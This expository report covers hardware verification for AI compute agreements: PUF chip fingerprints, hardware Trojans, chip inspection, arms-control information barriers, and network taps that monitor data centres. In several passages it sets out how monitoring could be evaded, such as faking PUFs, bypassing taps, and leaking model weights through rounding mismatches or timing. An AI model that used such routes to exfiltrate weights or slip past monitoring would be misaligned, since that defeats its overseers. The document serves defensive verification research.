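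Researchers have also copied the physical behaviour itself. In 2013 a team in Berlin altered a chip with a focused ion beam, a tool that chip makers use to edit prototype circuits, so that its SRAM gave the same response as another chip's. This required a specialised laboratory and physical access to both chips. In 2023 another team manipulated the contents of an SRAM PUF by deliberately ageing its cells, and proposed a countermeasure that Ferens and colleagues say fixed the problem.

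Few experiments of this kind have been published. Only about 3% of the modelling attempts in the review by Ferens and colleagues were invasive, and they regard research on invasive attacks as significantly underdeveloped. A verifier would be unwise to find the small number reassuring, since a state laboratory that could copy PUFs cheaply would have no reason to publish.

*Photonic processors that carry their own unclonable fingerprint* (2026) repeats the usual defence that probing a PUF tends to alter the structure that produces its response. How well this works depends on the type of PUF. In Pappu's epoxy tokens, light passes through much of the material before reaching the camera, so one small hole changed nearly half the bits. In an SRAM PUF, the cells are separate, so damaging one may change only one bit.

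Error correction makes small changes harder to notice. Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, say that designers can make codes that recover the key when up to 25% of the bits are wrong. A device with such a code would produce the right key after a hot day, but also after an intrusion that changed 5% of its cells. To detect tampering with the PUF, a verifier would have to check the number of corrected errors as well as the key.

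An attacker may be able to steal a chip's signing key without attacking the PUF itself, and a stolen key is as easy to copy as one stored in fuses. To sign a message, the chip has to turn the PUF's fingerprint into a key and use that key in ordinary circuits. Katzenbeisser and colleagues warn that the error-correcting and cryptographic circuits, and their connections to the PUF, usually need protection against probing. These parts also need protection against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as power consumption.

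Keeping the key only briefly, as defenders propose, is difficult in a device that runs continuously. An SRAM PUF produces its fingerprint only after the memory has lost power completely. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that resetting a typical ARM microcontroller (a small processor with built-in memory) doesn't cut the power to its SRAM. A tap that must record all traffic can't keep switching itself off to recover its key. Unless its designers give the PUF a separate power supply, the tap may have to keep the key in ordinary memory for months.

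Copying a PUF also takes time and access. To replace one tap, a prover would have to take the original to a laboratory, keep it there long enough to read it, and install a substitute without leaving a suspicious gap in the records. Repeating this for thousands of chips would be much harder. A PUF therefore gives guards and cameras more time to catch the prover, but it helps little if the prover can remove the device unobserved.

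### Temperature, voltage and ageing

Engineers have come closer to solving the reliability problem. Katzenbeisser and colleagues tested five types of PUF on 96 chips between −40 and +85 °C, at supply voltages within 10% of normal. With error correction, all five types were stable enough for practical use.

Their unpredictability varied more. The arbiter PUFs' responses contained very little randomness, and temperature affected the randomness of two memory types, flip-flop and latch PUFs. SRAM PUFs did well on both measures. Ring-oscillator PUFs did well on average, but an attacker could guess some of their responses with high probability.

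Even similar chips can behave differently. Zeinzinger and colleagues compared two closely related microcontrollers, using 14 boards of each and reference fingerprints taken at 25 °C. The average share of wrong bits was:

| Microcontroller | 10 °C | 25 °C | 50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F401RE | 5.29% | 3.87% | 5.35% |
| STM32F446RE | 6.79% | 4.24% | 7.72% |

In the worst reading from the second model, 11.4% of the bits were wrong. The temperature difference between enrolment and use matters more than the temperature itself, so a verifier should enrol its taps at the temperature of the racks where they will work.

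Ageing gradually makes an SRAM cell's start-up value less predictable. While the cell holds its usual value, the transistor that is switched on ages faster, which reduces the difference between transistors that decides the start-up value. Overwriting the fingerprint after use can slow this down, and the chip should do that anyway to keep the fingerprint secret.

Wang, Selimis and colleagues switched 16 small computer boards on and off about ten times a minute for two years, collecting around 175 million readings. The average error rate rose from 2.49% to 2.97%, and the worst board reached 3.25%. Earlier tests that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage had suggested a rise from 5.3% to 7.2%. The team worked for the PUF vendor Intrinsic-ID. The boards ran at room temperature, while a tap might sit in hot air for five years. Still, the measured error rates are far below the 25% that error-correcting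 codes can handle.

Designers can reduce errors further by using only the most stable cells. In *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025), this kept the rate of flipped bits at 1% under normal conditions, 1.33% at high temperature and 1.67% after five hours of continuous operation. This method requires a larger area of memory, which a network tap can easily accommodate.

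Deliberate interference is a bigger worry for a verifier than ordinary noise. A prover could overheat a tap until it fails identification, then blame a cooling fault. Repeated failures might pressure the verifier to accept more wrong bits, which would make a counterfeit easier to pass off. Temperature and voltage records from the verifier's own sensors would help settle such disputes. The parties could also agree in advance that a tap that fails twice goes out of service, whatever the cause.

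### Cheating by the maker

A dishonest manufacturer could build a fake PUF instead of copying a real one. It could put a small cipher in each chip, give each chip a different secret key, and add some artificial noise. The responses would look random, differ by about 50% between chips, and change slightly from one reading to the next, but the manufacturer could calculate them all in advance. Cryptographers call a device with such hidden properties a malicious PUF. Testing its responses wouldn't reveal the trick, because nobody without the key can distinguish a good cipher's output from random bits.

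A maker may also be able to produce genuine PUFs that resemble one another. *Noise-limited secret key agreement with twin optical physically unclonable functions* (Nikolopoulos, 2026) studies "twin" PUFs that a manufacturer deliberately makes alike so that two people can derive the same key. Researchers have made pairs from carbon nanotubes whose responses agree about 95% of the time. With 8% noise added, such a twin would differ from the enrolled device in about 31 of 256 bits, well within a limit of 64.

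Nikolopoulos distinguishes this from cloning because a trusted manufacturer makes both devices under the same conditions and they are not exact copies. A verifier can't assume the manufacturer is trustworthy. The result applies to specially made structures, though. The 3D-printed optical twins he discusses have much higher error rates, and nobody has shown that a factory can make matching pairs of ordinary SRAM chips in the same way. The ageing experiment suggests another route, since Ferens and colleagues say the technique would let a manufacturer control what an SRAM PUF contains.

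The verifier can avoid most of these problems by making its own PUFs, or by attaching random materials it has mixed itself. Buying a chip and enrolling it in-house gives weaker protection, because this shows that the same chip comes back later but doesn't rule out that the manufacturer can imitate it.

### TroPUF

A manufacturer could also hide a Trojan inside a real PUF. In *TroPUF*, Marcarelli and Rezaei (2026) simulated four arbiter-based designs with three kinds of trigger. The first activated the Trojan after three particular challenges in the right order, the second after a certain number of uses, and the third after a challenge with a particular hash. Once active, the Trojan either forced the output to a fixed value or repeated one old response.

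Until the Trojan was activated, the usual tests of PUF quality showed almost no difference between PUFs with and without it. In the simplest design, 48.7% of the output bits were ones in both cases, and the figure rose to about 99% after activation. The extra circuitry was small, and its estimated power consumption was too low to stand out.

The study shows less about real hardware than these numbers suggest. A dormant Trojan is designed to leave the output unchanged, so output tests were bound to miss it. The simulation also left out the physical delays that make an arbiter PUF work. As a result, a machine-learning attack on the clean arbiter PUF did no better than chance with 50,000 challenge-response pairs, although about 2,000 are enough to model a realistic arbiter PUF. The study therefore can't show whether a Trojan would affect a real chip's resistance to such attacks.

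Good test scores at enrolment are no evidence of honest manufacture. The Trojans that Marcarelli and Rezaei simulated would be of limited use to a prover, since a tap that always gave the same response would fail the next check. They would work better as sabotage, for example by disabling many taps on the same day in what looked like an ordinary fault. A Trojan that left the PUF alone and falsified the tap's traffic hashes would be more useful to the prover, and no test of the PUF would find it either.

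### Cheating by whoever holds the records

A strong PUF also requires trust in whoever stores its challenge-response pairs or the model that replaces them. Li and Zhuang (2025) write in *Rethinking PUF Design for Scalable Edge AI* that making a PUF harder to model improves security but also makes it harder for a legitimate server to use a model instead of a huge database.

Temporary access to the PUF's internal signals during enrolment avoids this problem, but Li and Zhuang ask how designers can be sure that no hidden access remains afterwards. A verifier with a few thousand taps can avoid the need for this access by storing the challenge-response pairs.

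Secret records also make it difficult to prove cheating to others. Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but only the verifier knows what a strong PUF should have answered. If the verifier announces that a tap has failed, the prover can accuse it of changing the records. The verifier could guard against this by giving the prover hashes of the stored pairs at enrolment, each mixed with a secret random number, and revealing the disputed pair later. This would prove that the records hadn't changed since enrolment, but not that they were correct at the start. A weak PUF that produces a signing key avoids the problem, because both sides can keep the public key.

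### What a PUF says about the rest of the device

Even a perfect PUF identifies only the structure it measures. If the prover added a transmitter to a tap's circuit board, moved the tap to another cable or put its processor into a different box, the PUF would respond as before. Some designs extend the PUF across an enclosure so that opening it changes the response, but the cables outside remain unchecked.

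Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals for their FlexHEG devices, including access to data about the chip's work, accurate timekeeping and freedom from backdoors. A PUF could help a device authenticate its messages and keep its stored data confidential, but it contributes little to most of the other goals.

The value of a correct response also depends on who controls the measurement. In hands-on authentication, the verifier has full control of the object and measures it with trusted instruments. An attacker who knows every correct response can still fail, because they must produce a physical object that behaves like the original. In hands-off authentication, the verifier sends a challenge from a distance and receives a reply. An attacker who has recorded the PUF's behaviour can look up the right answer without having the PUF, and one who has the PUF can use it to answer from another building.

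A daily check over the network is therefore hands-off, while photographing an optical tag with the inspector's own camera is hands-on. Electronic PUFs fall in between. An inspector can hold the tap and plug in their own computer, but the chip's own circuits still measure the PUF and report the result, so a counterfeit chip with a look-up table could give the same report.

Quantum physics offers a partial remedy for optical PUFs. The verifier sends a challenge made of very few photons, and an attacker who measures them destroys most of the information about what the challenge was. With *n* photons and a challenge space of *K* dimensions, an attacker who tries to work out the challenge by measuring it passes one round with probability at most

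(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *K*).

For one photon and 1,000 dimensions, this is about 0.2%, and the probability of passing three independent rounds is less than one in 100 million. Researchers have demonstrated the idea in the laboratory, but the photons limit it to less than about 10 km. It also assumes that the attacker can't build an optical device that transforms the light in the same way as the PUF. Even then, the verifier learns only that the token is at the other end of the fibre, so someone still has to make sure it is attached to the right tap.

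### Uses that survive

When inspectors visit in person, random optical tags remain useful for parts without electronics, such as optical splitters. The verifier can make the tags at home, photograph them before delivery, and bring its own light and camera to each inspection. The verifier then doesn't need to trust the prover's chips, but the tag must be attached so that nobody can move it intact to another part.

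A weak PUF is a reasonable place to keep a signing key inside a tap that the verifier builds itself, because the tap then holds no key to steal while it is switched off for shipping or storage. This use makes the PUF one of the extra layers that Cankaya's overview allows.

Ageing can also be useful. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) describes using age-related changes in SRAM to recognise used chips sold as new. An inspector could apply the same idea to spares that a prover says are unused, if the verifier recorded their fingerprints beforehand. However, two years of use added only about half a percentage point to the average error in Wang and Selimis's test, while warming a chip from 25 to 50 °C added 1.5 to 3.5 points in Zeinzinger and colleagues' test. The inspector would therefore need to measure each spare at the temperature of its original reading and compare many spares before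 accusing anyone of having used them.

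## Inspecting boards and chips

Signing keys and PUFs leave the rest of a device unchecked, so an inspector has to look for added or altered parts directly. The most thorough inspections take the longest, and removing a chip's layers destroys it:

| Inspection | What it finds | What it misses | Time or cost | Does the device survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the outside | Damaged enclosures, extra cables, radio leaks | Anything inside a closed case | Low, with no downtime | Yes |
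| Opening the case | Undeclared drives, cards and antennas | Parts hidden inside other parts; altered chips | The server is out of service meanwhile | Yes |
| Electrical measurement | Parts that someone has added, removed or replaced | Changes that predate the reference measurement | Low, once a reference exists | Yes |
| X-ray comparison | Chip packages with the wrong internal construction | Changes to individual transistors | An X-ray machine and a known-good part | Normally |
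| Removing layers under an electron microscope | Added or replaced logic circuits | Look-alike circuits; changes to doping | One to two days of imaging for 1 to 2 mm² of chip | No |

### Looking and opening

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from MIRI, where Cankaya works, predicts that inspectors could check most of a data centre from the outside. They could test a radio-proof enclosure, for example, by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring how much of the signal escapes. A verifier can also make its own devices easier to inspect by setting their electronics in transparent resin.

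Opening a server takes it out of service, but reveals undeclared hardware. MIRI gives the example of a hidden hard drive. Some verification schemes regularly wipe the memory of AI servers so that no undeclared model survives, but a hidden drive could keep a copy. Smaller items are harder to find. An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, and the prover could run one through almost any solid part.

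A hall with 100,000 AI chips has about 12,500 eight-chip servers. A team that needed an hour to inspect each one would take six years of 40-hour weeks to finish, so it would have to open a random sample.

### Electrical tests

Under the draft security standard by Thiergart and colleagues, operators would test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery. The tests check that the host computer cannot read the chip's protected memory, that attestation produces valid signatures, and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A verifier could run the same tests, but they only show that these features work under test conditions. A hardware Trojan might disable the features only when it receives a particular 64-bit number, and trying every possible number at a billion per second would take 585 years.

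Inspectors can also look for physical changes without having to trigger them. One way is to measure impedance, a circuit's opposition to alternating current, which varies with frequency. The components on a board affect the impedance of its power supply network, so an inspector who measured the board when it was new can measure it again and compare the results.

*There's Waldo* examines whether such measurements can also help identify the altered component. The researchers tampered with circuit boards in various ways and trained a classifier on the resulting impedance curves. It was right 96.7% of the time, which would mean about 33 errors in every 1,000 boards. They then worked out which frequencies had most influenced each decision, which gives an analyst a clue about what changed. The classifier learned only from tampering that the researchers had thought of, so it may do worse against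 an unfamiliar attack.

In related experiments, researchers loaded a measuring circuit onto FPGAs, the configurable chips that suit network taps. The circuit detected even a probe held near the chip or light polishing of its package. This could warn a verifier that someone is preparing to attack a tap, but a counterfeit chip could report the expected curve. Another experiment used a small external sensor at the surface of the package and detected changes inside the chip without activating any malicious circuit. An inspector could bring such a sensor and would not have to rely on the chip's own report.

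### X-rays

SAE International's *AS6171/5 Techniques for Suspect/Counterfeit EEE Parts Detection by Radiological Test Methods* describes how industry uses X-rays to find counterfeit electronics. An inspector compares the inside of a part with a known-good example or, if there isn't one, with other parts from a uniform batch. Comparing parts within a batch can expose one altered chip among a hundred, but not a change the factory made to all of them. Even a known-good example is useful only if the prover had no chance to alter it.

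The draft by Thiergart and colleagues calls for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards. It lists X-rays, material analysis and electrical testing as suitable techniques, but does not specify how often to repeat the inspections.

Ordinary X-rays are too coarse to check individual logic circuits. X-ray methods with high enough resolution currently need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. Most inspectors therefore have to destroy a chip to check its circuits.

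### Comparing a chip with its design

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well an electron microscope can find changes in real chips. They used four chips, from the manufacturing generations known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Smaller numbers mean newer generations with smaller circuits.

Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter the finished chips, so they altered the design files. A "red team" made ten changes per chip by adding or replacing standard cells, the small ready-made blocks of transistors that carry out logical operations. A "blue team" then looked for places where chip and file disagreed, without knowing what had changed or where:

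1. It milled and etched away silicon from the back of the chip until it reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. It took several thousand microscope images and joined them together.
3. Software cut out each cell and compared it with a reference image of the type listed in the design file.

| Chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
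| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. Dust caused some of them, and on the 28-nanometre chip a hair could hide a row of cells. All three missed changes were on that chip. Puschner and colleagues suggested that a better microscope and better software would help.

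The team examined only the lowest layer, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. The chips were also tiny. The examined part of the 28-nanometre chip covered slightly less than 1 mm², while an H100 covers about 814 mm². At the same speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image a single layer of an H100. It would probably take longer, because the H100's circuits are much smaller.

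### Cells that look alike

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, went back to the same images to find out whether better equipment would solve the problem. Seen from behind, a cell shows a pattern of bright dots, which are its metal contacts. Dorschel and colleagues averaged up to 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then compared the patterns of cells that have the same width but do different things. Their similarity score is

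similarity = contacts that line up / all contacts in both cells.

If two cells have 16 contacts between them and 12 line up, the score is 0.75. The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 for the three older generations and 0.50 for the 28-nanometre chip. That chip had five pairs of cells with a score of 1, so the method could not tell the two cells in each pair apart. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre chip had none, but its highest score was 0.97.

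Most of the look-alikes are logical opposites, so one outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0. The team showed why this matters by altering the design of a small processor. Replacing two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, gave every program full privileges. The attacker would need access to the design files at the factory or on their way there, but no help from the rest of the factory. The team tested the altered designs only in simulation.

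The defence adds little overhead for anyone who controls the design. Excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs made the 28-nanometre processor 0.013% larger, worsened its timing by 0.047% and increased its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

Dorschel and colleagues also made the search less sensitive to noise by checking whether a cell looks more like another type than its declared one. The original method checked whether the cell looked sufficiently like its declared type. On the original test, the new method found all 40 changes, but it raised many more false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, where bright flaws in the images resembled contacts.

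The 28-nanometre misses in the 2023 study were not a fundamental limit, since the same images were good enough to find the missed replacements. However, the red team chose its replacements at random, and an informed attacker would choose identical-looking cells. A verifier that designs its own tap can avoid those cells, but one inspecting chips already in use has to accept the designer's choice. Trojans that change only a chip's impurities, or doping, can also escape layout inspection, although more expensive microscopy can reveal some of them.

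### When the designer is also under suspicion

Both studies assume that the design file is honest and that someone tampers with the chip later. In an agreement between rival states, the designer may be the suspect. Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier could check chips in that case:

1. The designer discloses the design, or at least the design of the part responsible for security.
2. The verifier picks chips at random, removes their layers one at a time and images each layer.
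3. It checks that the physical layout matches the disclosed layout.
4. It works out the circuit from the layout, and checks that this matches the disclosed circuit.
5. It searches the disclosed circuit for backdoors, if possible with mathematical proofs that the circuit does what it should.

The semiconductor industry already removes layers from chips and reconstructs their circuits to investigate faults and settle patent disputes. Ruling out a backdoor is much harder, because the designer can put one in both the published design and the chip, and the two will still match.

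The same inspection could catch a designer who lies about a chip's speed. If a chip can do twice as much as its data sheet claims, a prover could run an undeclared job alongside the declared one without seeming to exceed the chip's capacity. Counting the arithmetic circuits would show how much the chip can do in each clock cycle.

To save time, a verifier could spread the work over many copies of the chip and examine a different layer of each, or use microscopes with many electron beams. At the speed of the 2023 study, a hundred microscopes could image one layer of an H100 in about 13 days. Baker and colleagues also suggest examining only the security module. If the module covered 1 mm², one microscope could image a layer of it in a day or two, but the verifier would still have to confirm that the module controls the rest of the chip and isn't a decoy.

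Baker and colleagues consider most of these steps ambitious, and warn that they may be slow and expensive and may require companies to reveal valuable designs. They think the steps are most needed where the prover operates chips from suppliers the verifier doesn't trust, as in on-chip verification, and less needed for separate devices such as taps.

### What nuclear arms control achieved

Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to processors that two rival states can both trust. He says that nuclear arms control failed for three decades to establish such trust in any but the simplest chips, and he quotes a review that found no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

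Nuclear weapons inspectors face a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the measurements would reveal how to build one. The usual proposal is an information barrier, a device that takes the secret measurements and shows the inspector only a simple result, such as a green or red light. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron explain in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* that both sides have to trust the same machine. The host worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host has rigged it to show green.

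By 2018, researchers had spent 30 years working on how to win both sides' trust, according to Benz and Tolk's *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*. The paper describes American expert groups that began meeting on the problem in 1999 and 2000.

"Failed" is too strong, though. A joint American and Russian paper (Tolk et al., 2007) reports that Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had built a "trusted processor" for information barriers. VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, had helped evaluate it and was developing its own. Engineers on both sides could therefore build such devices and discuss them with each other, but getting two governments to rely on the same device was harder.

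Other researchers tried to simplify the electronics or avoid them. Brotz and Hymel (2016), in *Framework for Evaluating Authentication Methods for Treaty-Related Processor Systems*, describe the conventional view that more complex equipment is harder to trust, which makes the processor look like the hardest part to trust. Glaser (2018), in *Hardware Security at the Limit*, presented a radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, that stores secret data only on punched cards. The processor's designers would not have thought to hide a backdoor in it for warhead inspections decades later. Philippe and Glaser (2014) worked on detectors with no electronics, and FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes another method that protects the secrets by physical means, without electronics or software.

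Sandia is still working on the problem. *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control*, by Brotz, Polack and colleagues, describes work toward a design that engineers could adapt to different measurements. *A Software-Based Information Barrier for Nuclear Arms Control*, by Negus, Goss and colleagues (2024), proposes replacing custom hardware with software, partly because custom hardware limits what the barrier can compute. According to Padilla, Siefert and colleagues, the main difficulty is still building a barrier that an inspector can authenticate.

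This history supports Cankaya's view that the problem is hard and unsolved. It is weaker evidence that nobody can solve it, because governments have had little need for a solution. New START, the 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia, allowed only simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain objects were not nuclear. Inspectors tested the counters by holding them near a known source. A treaty that depended on more sophisticated devices might have brought more money and more pressure to agree. But an AI chip has billions of transistors, while a 6502 has a few thousand, so the AI version of the problem is much harder than the one arms-control researchers have been working on.

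### Comparing separately trusted devices

Cankaya's alternative is to let each side use a device it trusts and compare the results, as when the prover recalculates the hashes from the verifier's tap. When the verifier wants to examine a sample of the recorded work, each side's computer likewise repeats the job and decides whether it complied with the rules. If the two agree, the verifier receives the result. If they disagree, only that fact leaves the room, and an investigation follows.

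This protects the prover well. The verifier's computer may have had access to a secret model, but it cannot send the model out, because the prover's computer would not produce the same output. Cankaya notes that a small leak remains, because the verifier's computer could be programmed to give a wrong answer, and the disagreement would convey one bit, such as whether the data contained a particular file. He therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults they will tolerate. The timing or brightness of the signal could also carry a hidden message, so the prover's equipment retransmits the signal in a clean form.

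The comparison protects the verifier much less. If the prover can make the verifier's computer report "compliant" when it should not, the prover can program its own computer to report the same thing, and the two will agree. The verifier's safety therefore depends on the security of its own computer.

A verifier can improve its position by using several devices of its own from different suppliers. Baker and colleagues say that this could expose backdoors, provided that whoever planted them did not coordinate. Let *p* be the chance that the prover can corrupt any one device through a weakness peculiar to it, and *c* the chance that all the devices share a flaw that the prover can exploit. If *n* devices have to agree, the chance that the prover can corrupt them all is

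P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

Suppose *p* is 5% and *c* is 1%. The prover then has a 6% chance of success against one device, 1.2% against two, and 1.0% against three. The third device helps much less than the second because most of the risk remaining after two devices comes from the shared flaw.

Shared flaws are difficult to avoid. Two devices with different labels may contain the same processor, or their makers may have used the same design software. SAFER PATH, an earlier research system that Cankaya cites, was meant to compare results from physically different processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one FPGA, so a Trojan in that FPGA could have affected all of them. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues similarly requires two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on links between buildings. It lists as an open question whether even several such devices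 could protect a long-distance link from a hostile state.

Diversity is even harder to achieve when the chips have to repeat AI computations. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so different chips can get slightly different results from the same job. Verde, another system that Cankaya cites, got identical results on several GPU models by fixing the order of the calculations, but all of the models were made by Nvidia. If both sides used Nvidia chips to repeat the work, an American prover might know of a flaw in both sides' chips. Cankaya reduces this risk by letting the fast chips control as little as possible. A much simpler device, which its owner trusts, controls them and handles the security-critical tasks.

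Even a simple device is hard to secure completely. A tap on an optical cable needs a sophisticated signal processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya acknowledges that securing the supply of such processors takes years and expensive infrastructure, even when a state has to convince only itself that they are secure. He aims to deploy the system within weeks or months, so an early version would probably have to use commercial processors from several suppliers and accept some risk that they share a flaw.

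Both sides' computers may also run the same screening program to decide whether a job broke the rules. If that program fails to detect a forbidden training run, both computers will miss it, even if they are perfectly secure. Cankaya's design therefore keeps the evidence so that the verifier can check it again later with better software.

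## Checking wiring and installation

A tap records only the traffic on its own cable, even if both sides trust it completely. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* therefore puts "no bypass" first among its requirements: all traffic into and out of the monitored machines must pass through at least one tap. The prover chooses which cable carries the undeclared work, so tapping 99 cables out of 100 could still miss all of it. A single untapped fibre running at 400 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) could transfer a one-terabyte model out in 20 seconds.

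### Checking one pod

A pod is a group of racks with fast connections between them. One example is a pod of eight Nvidia racks with 72 GPUs each, worth about $32 million in total. Cankaya's system overview leaves open how to install taps securely, so the order of work here follows from what the published designs need, not from field experience.

The two sides first agree where the boundary runs and mark it on drawings of the racks, cables, pipes and floor. The prover supplies the drawings, so the inspectors treat them as claims to check. MIRI notes that deviations from an official design are easier to find in standard, portable parts such as servers than in the structure of a building.

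The inspectors then walk around the boundary and list everything that crosses it, including things that aren't meant to carry data:

| What crosses the boundary | Its ordinary purpose | What the verifier does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Front-end fibre | Customers' requests and the model's answers | Taps it |
| Storage fibre | Loading models and data | Taps it, or has the storage moved inside |
| Compute fibre | Sharing work with other pods | Has it removed, or taps it and checks random samples |
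| Management cable | Restarting servers, reading temperatures | Taps it, however slow it is |
| Power cables | Electricity | Filters and monitors them |
| Coolant pipes | Removing heat | Interrupts and earths them |
| Vents, doors and floor | Air and maintenance | Shields and guards them |

If something on the list is missing from the drawings, the prover has to explain it or take it out.

Next, the inspectors trace each data link from the server to its tap, and from the tap to the outside. They can check where a fibre goes by shining a light into one end and seeing where it comes out, rather than trusting its label. Tracing is easier if the prover keeps the networks physically separate. Some data centres send storage and front-end traffic through the same switches, which lets the prover reroute traffic without touching a cable. Cankaya considers the position of a wire better evidence than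 the addresses in the traffic.

To test a tap, the verifier generates a random file on the spot and sends it through the link. Both sides calculate the hashes the tap should produce and compare them with the hashes that arrive. They repeat the test in both directions and at full speed, because a tap that works on light traffic may drop data under load. The inspectors can also unplug the tapped cables and check that nobody outside can still reach the servers. This would expose a forgotten cable, but a hidden one could be left inactive during the test.

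Honest mistakes are also a risk. For *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a traffic monitor for two servers. They concede that it covers only the main network connection and the internal connections between GPUs, and that a complete monitor would also need to cover every other network card and the management networks. The monitor took readings only every 15 seconds, so a program could time its transmissions between readings.

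The inspectors then open a sample of servers to look for undeclared parts, as in any hardware inspection. At this stage they concentrate on parts that could communicate, such as antennas, ultrasonic devices and fibre that doesn't connect to anything on the drawings.

Finally, both sides record the result, including photographs, the identity of each tap and the strength of the light at the end of each fibre. A later drop in light strength could mean someone has inserted another splitter, although ageing lasers and dirty connectors have the same effect. The inspectors then seal the boundary. A repair that breaks a seal or moves a cable makes the record out of date, so the inspectors have to repeat the checks on whatever the technician could reach.

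### Optical splitters and one-way links

A passive splitter diverts part of the light in a fibre to the tap and lets the rest continue. It needs no power and adds no delay, but it makes the original signal weaker. Engineers measure the loss in decibels (dB), where 3 dB is about half the light and every 10 dB is a factor of ten:

loss = −10 × log₁₀(share of the light that continues).

A splitter that diverts 10% of the light weakens the original link by 0.46 dB, and one that diverts 5% weakens it by 0.22 dB. Joints and imperfections add as much as 0.3 dB of loss. Fast links have little light to spare, and some have much less than others. Cankaya expects that losing even half a decibel would measurably increase failures across a large data centre.

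Splitters should work on single-mode fibre, which has a very thin core and usually connects pods to each other. Many shorter links use multimode fibre, whose wider core allows cheaper lasers. The light diverted from these links would probably be too weak to read, so the prover might have to replace the fibre and the devices at each end.

Nobody can passively split a copper cable. A copper tap has to receive the electrical signal and send it on, which adds delay, and building one would probably require help from the companies that make the switches or signal-boosting chips. Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before anyone could manufacture such taps. Nvidia connects the GPUs inside its 72-GPU racks with copper, so for now that traffic cannot be tapped.

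The verifier also needs one-way data links. When it sends its chosen hashes into the room where both sides' computers repeat the work, the prover wants to be sure that no secrets return along the same fibre. An optical isolator lets light through in one direction and blocks light coming back, but it only works at the wavelengths it was designed for. Cankaya therefore suggests a sender with no light sensor and a receiver with no laser, so that neither end has the parts for two-way communication. The prover can also place splitters on both sides of the isolator and watch for light travelling the wrong way.

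Both sides can inspect these parts because none of them contains logic that could hide anything. An inspector checking a splitter mainly has to confirm that it has the right number of fibres and divides the light in the stated proportion.

### Fingerprinting everything that enters and leaves

The cluster fingerprinting proposal uses these parts at the edge of a data centre. Cankaya and colleagues published it in April 2026 and presented a revised version at a machine-learning conference that summer. Their Secure Gateway Device sits just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic, and handles each packet of data in three steps:

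1. It overwrites the parts of the packet's header (the delivery information) that the sender could choose freely, because the choices could spell out a hidden message.
2. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.
3. It hashes the contents of a group of packets and sends only the hash to the verifier.

The new header values have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack connections. But if one side picked them, it could use them to send messages of its own. So the two sides generate them together. Each commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they agree. If the verifier commits to 0110 and the prover to 1010, the result is 1100. Neither side can steer the result, because each has to commit before it learns the other's number.

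Hashing data in small groups weakens the prover's privacy, because the verifier can guess the contents. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 of them. If each hash covered one token in a standard wrapper, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess a meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing about 100 packets together.

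The prover has to keep the original data for as long as the verifier may ask for them. For 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, with 200 bytes per token, a year's output comes to

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 × 31,536,000 ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁸ bytes.

That would fill 45,000 hard drives of 28 terabytes each. At €500 per drive, they would cost €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The estimate leaves out backups and the machines that hold the drives, but it also assumes no compression and very wasteful packaging, so the real volume could be far smaller.

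The taps themselves are cheaper still. Cankaya calculates that 200,000 busy GPUs would exchange about 600 Gbit/s of language-model traffic with the outside world. He allows for 100 times as much because he doesn't know what else enters or leaves a real data centre. At that capacity, the parts would cost $885,000, about 0.01% of the data centre's $9.3 billion cost. This excludes guards and inspections.

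Some information can still leave through the tapped link. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatches when it repeats a computation, because of rounding differences, and a prover could hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs at full speed, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every output. Faked hardware failures could carry only about one kilobit a day.

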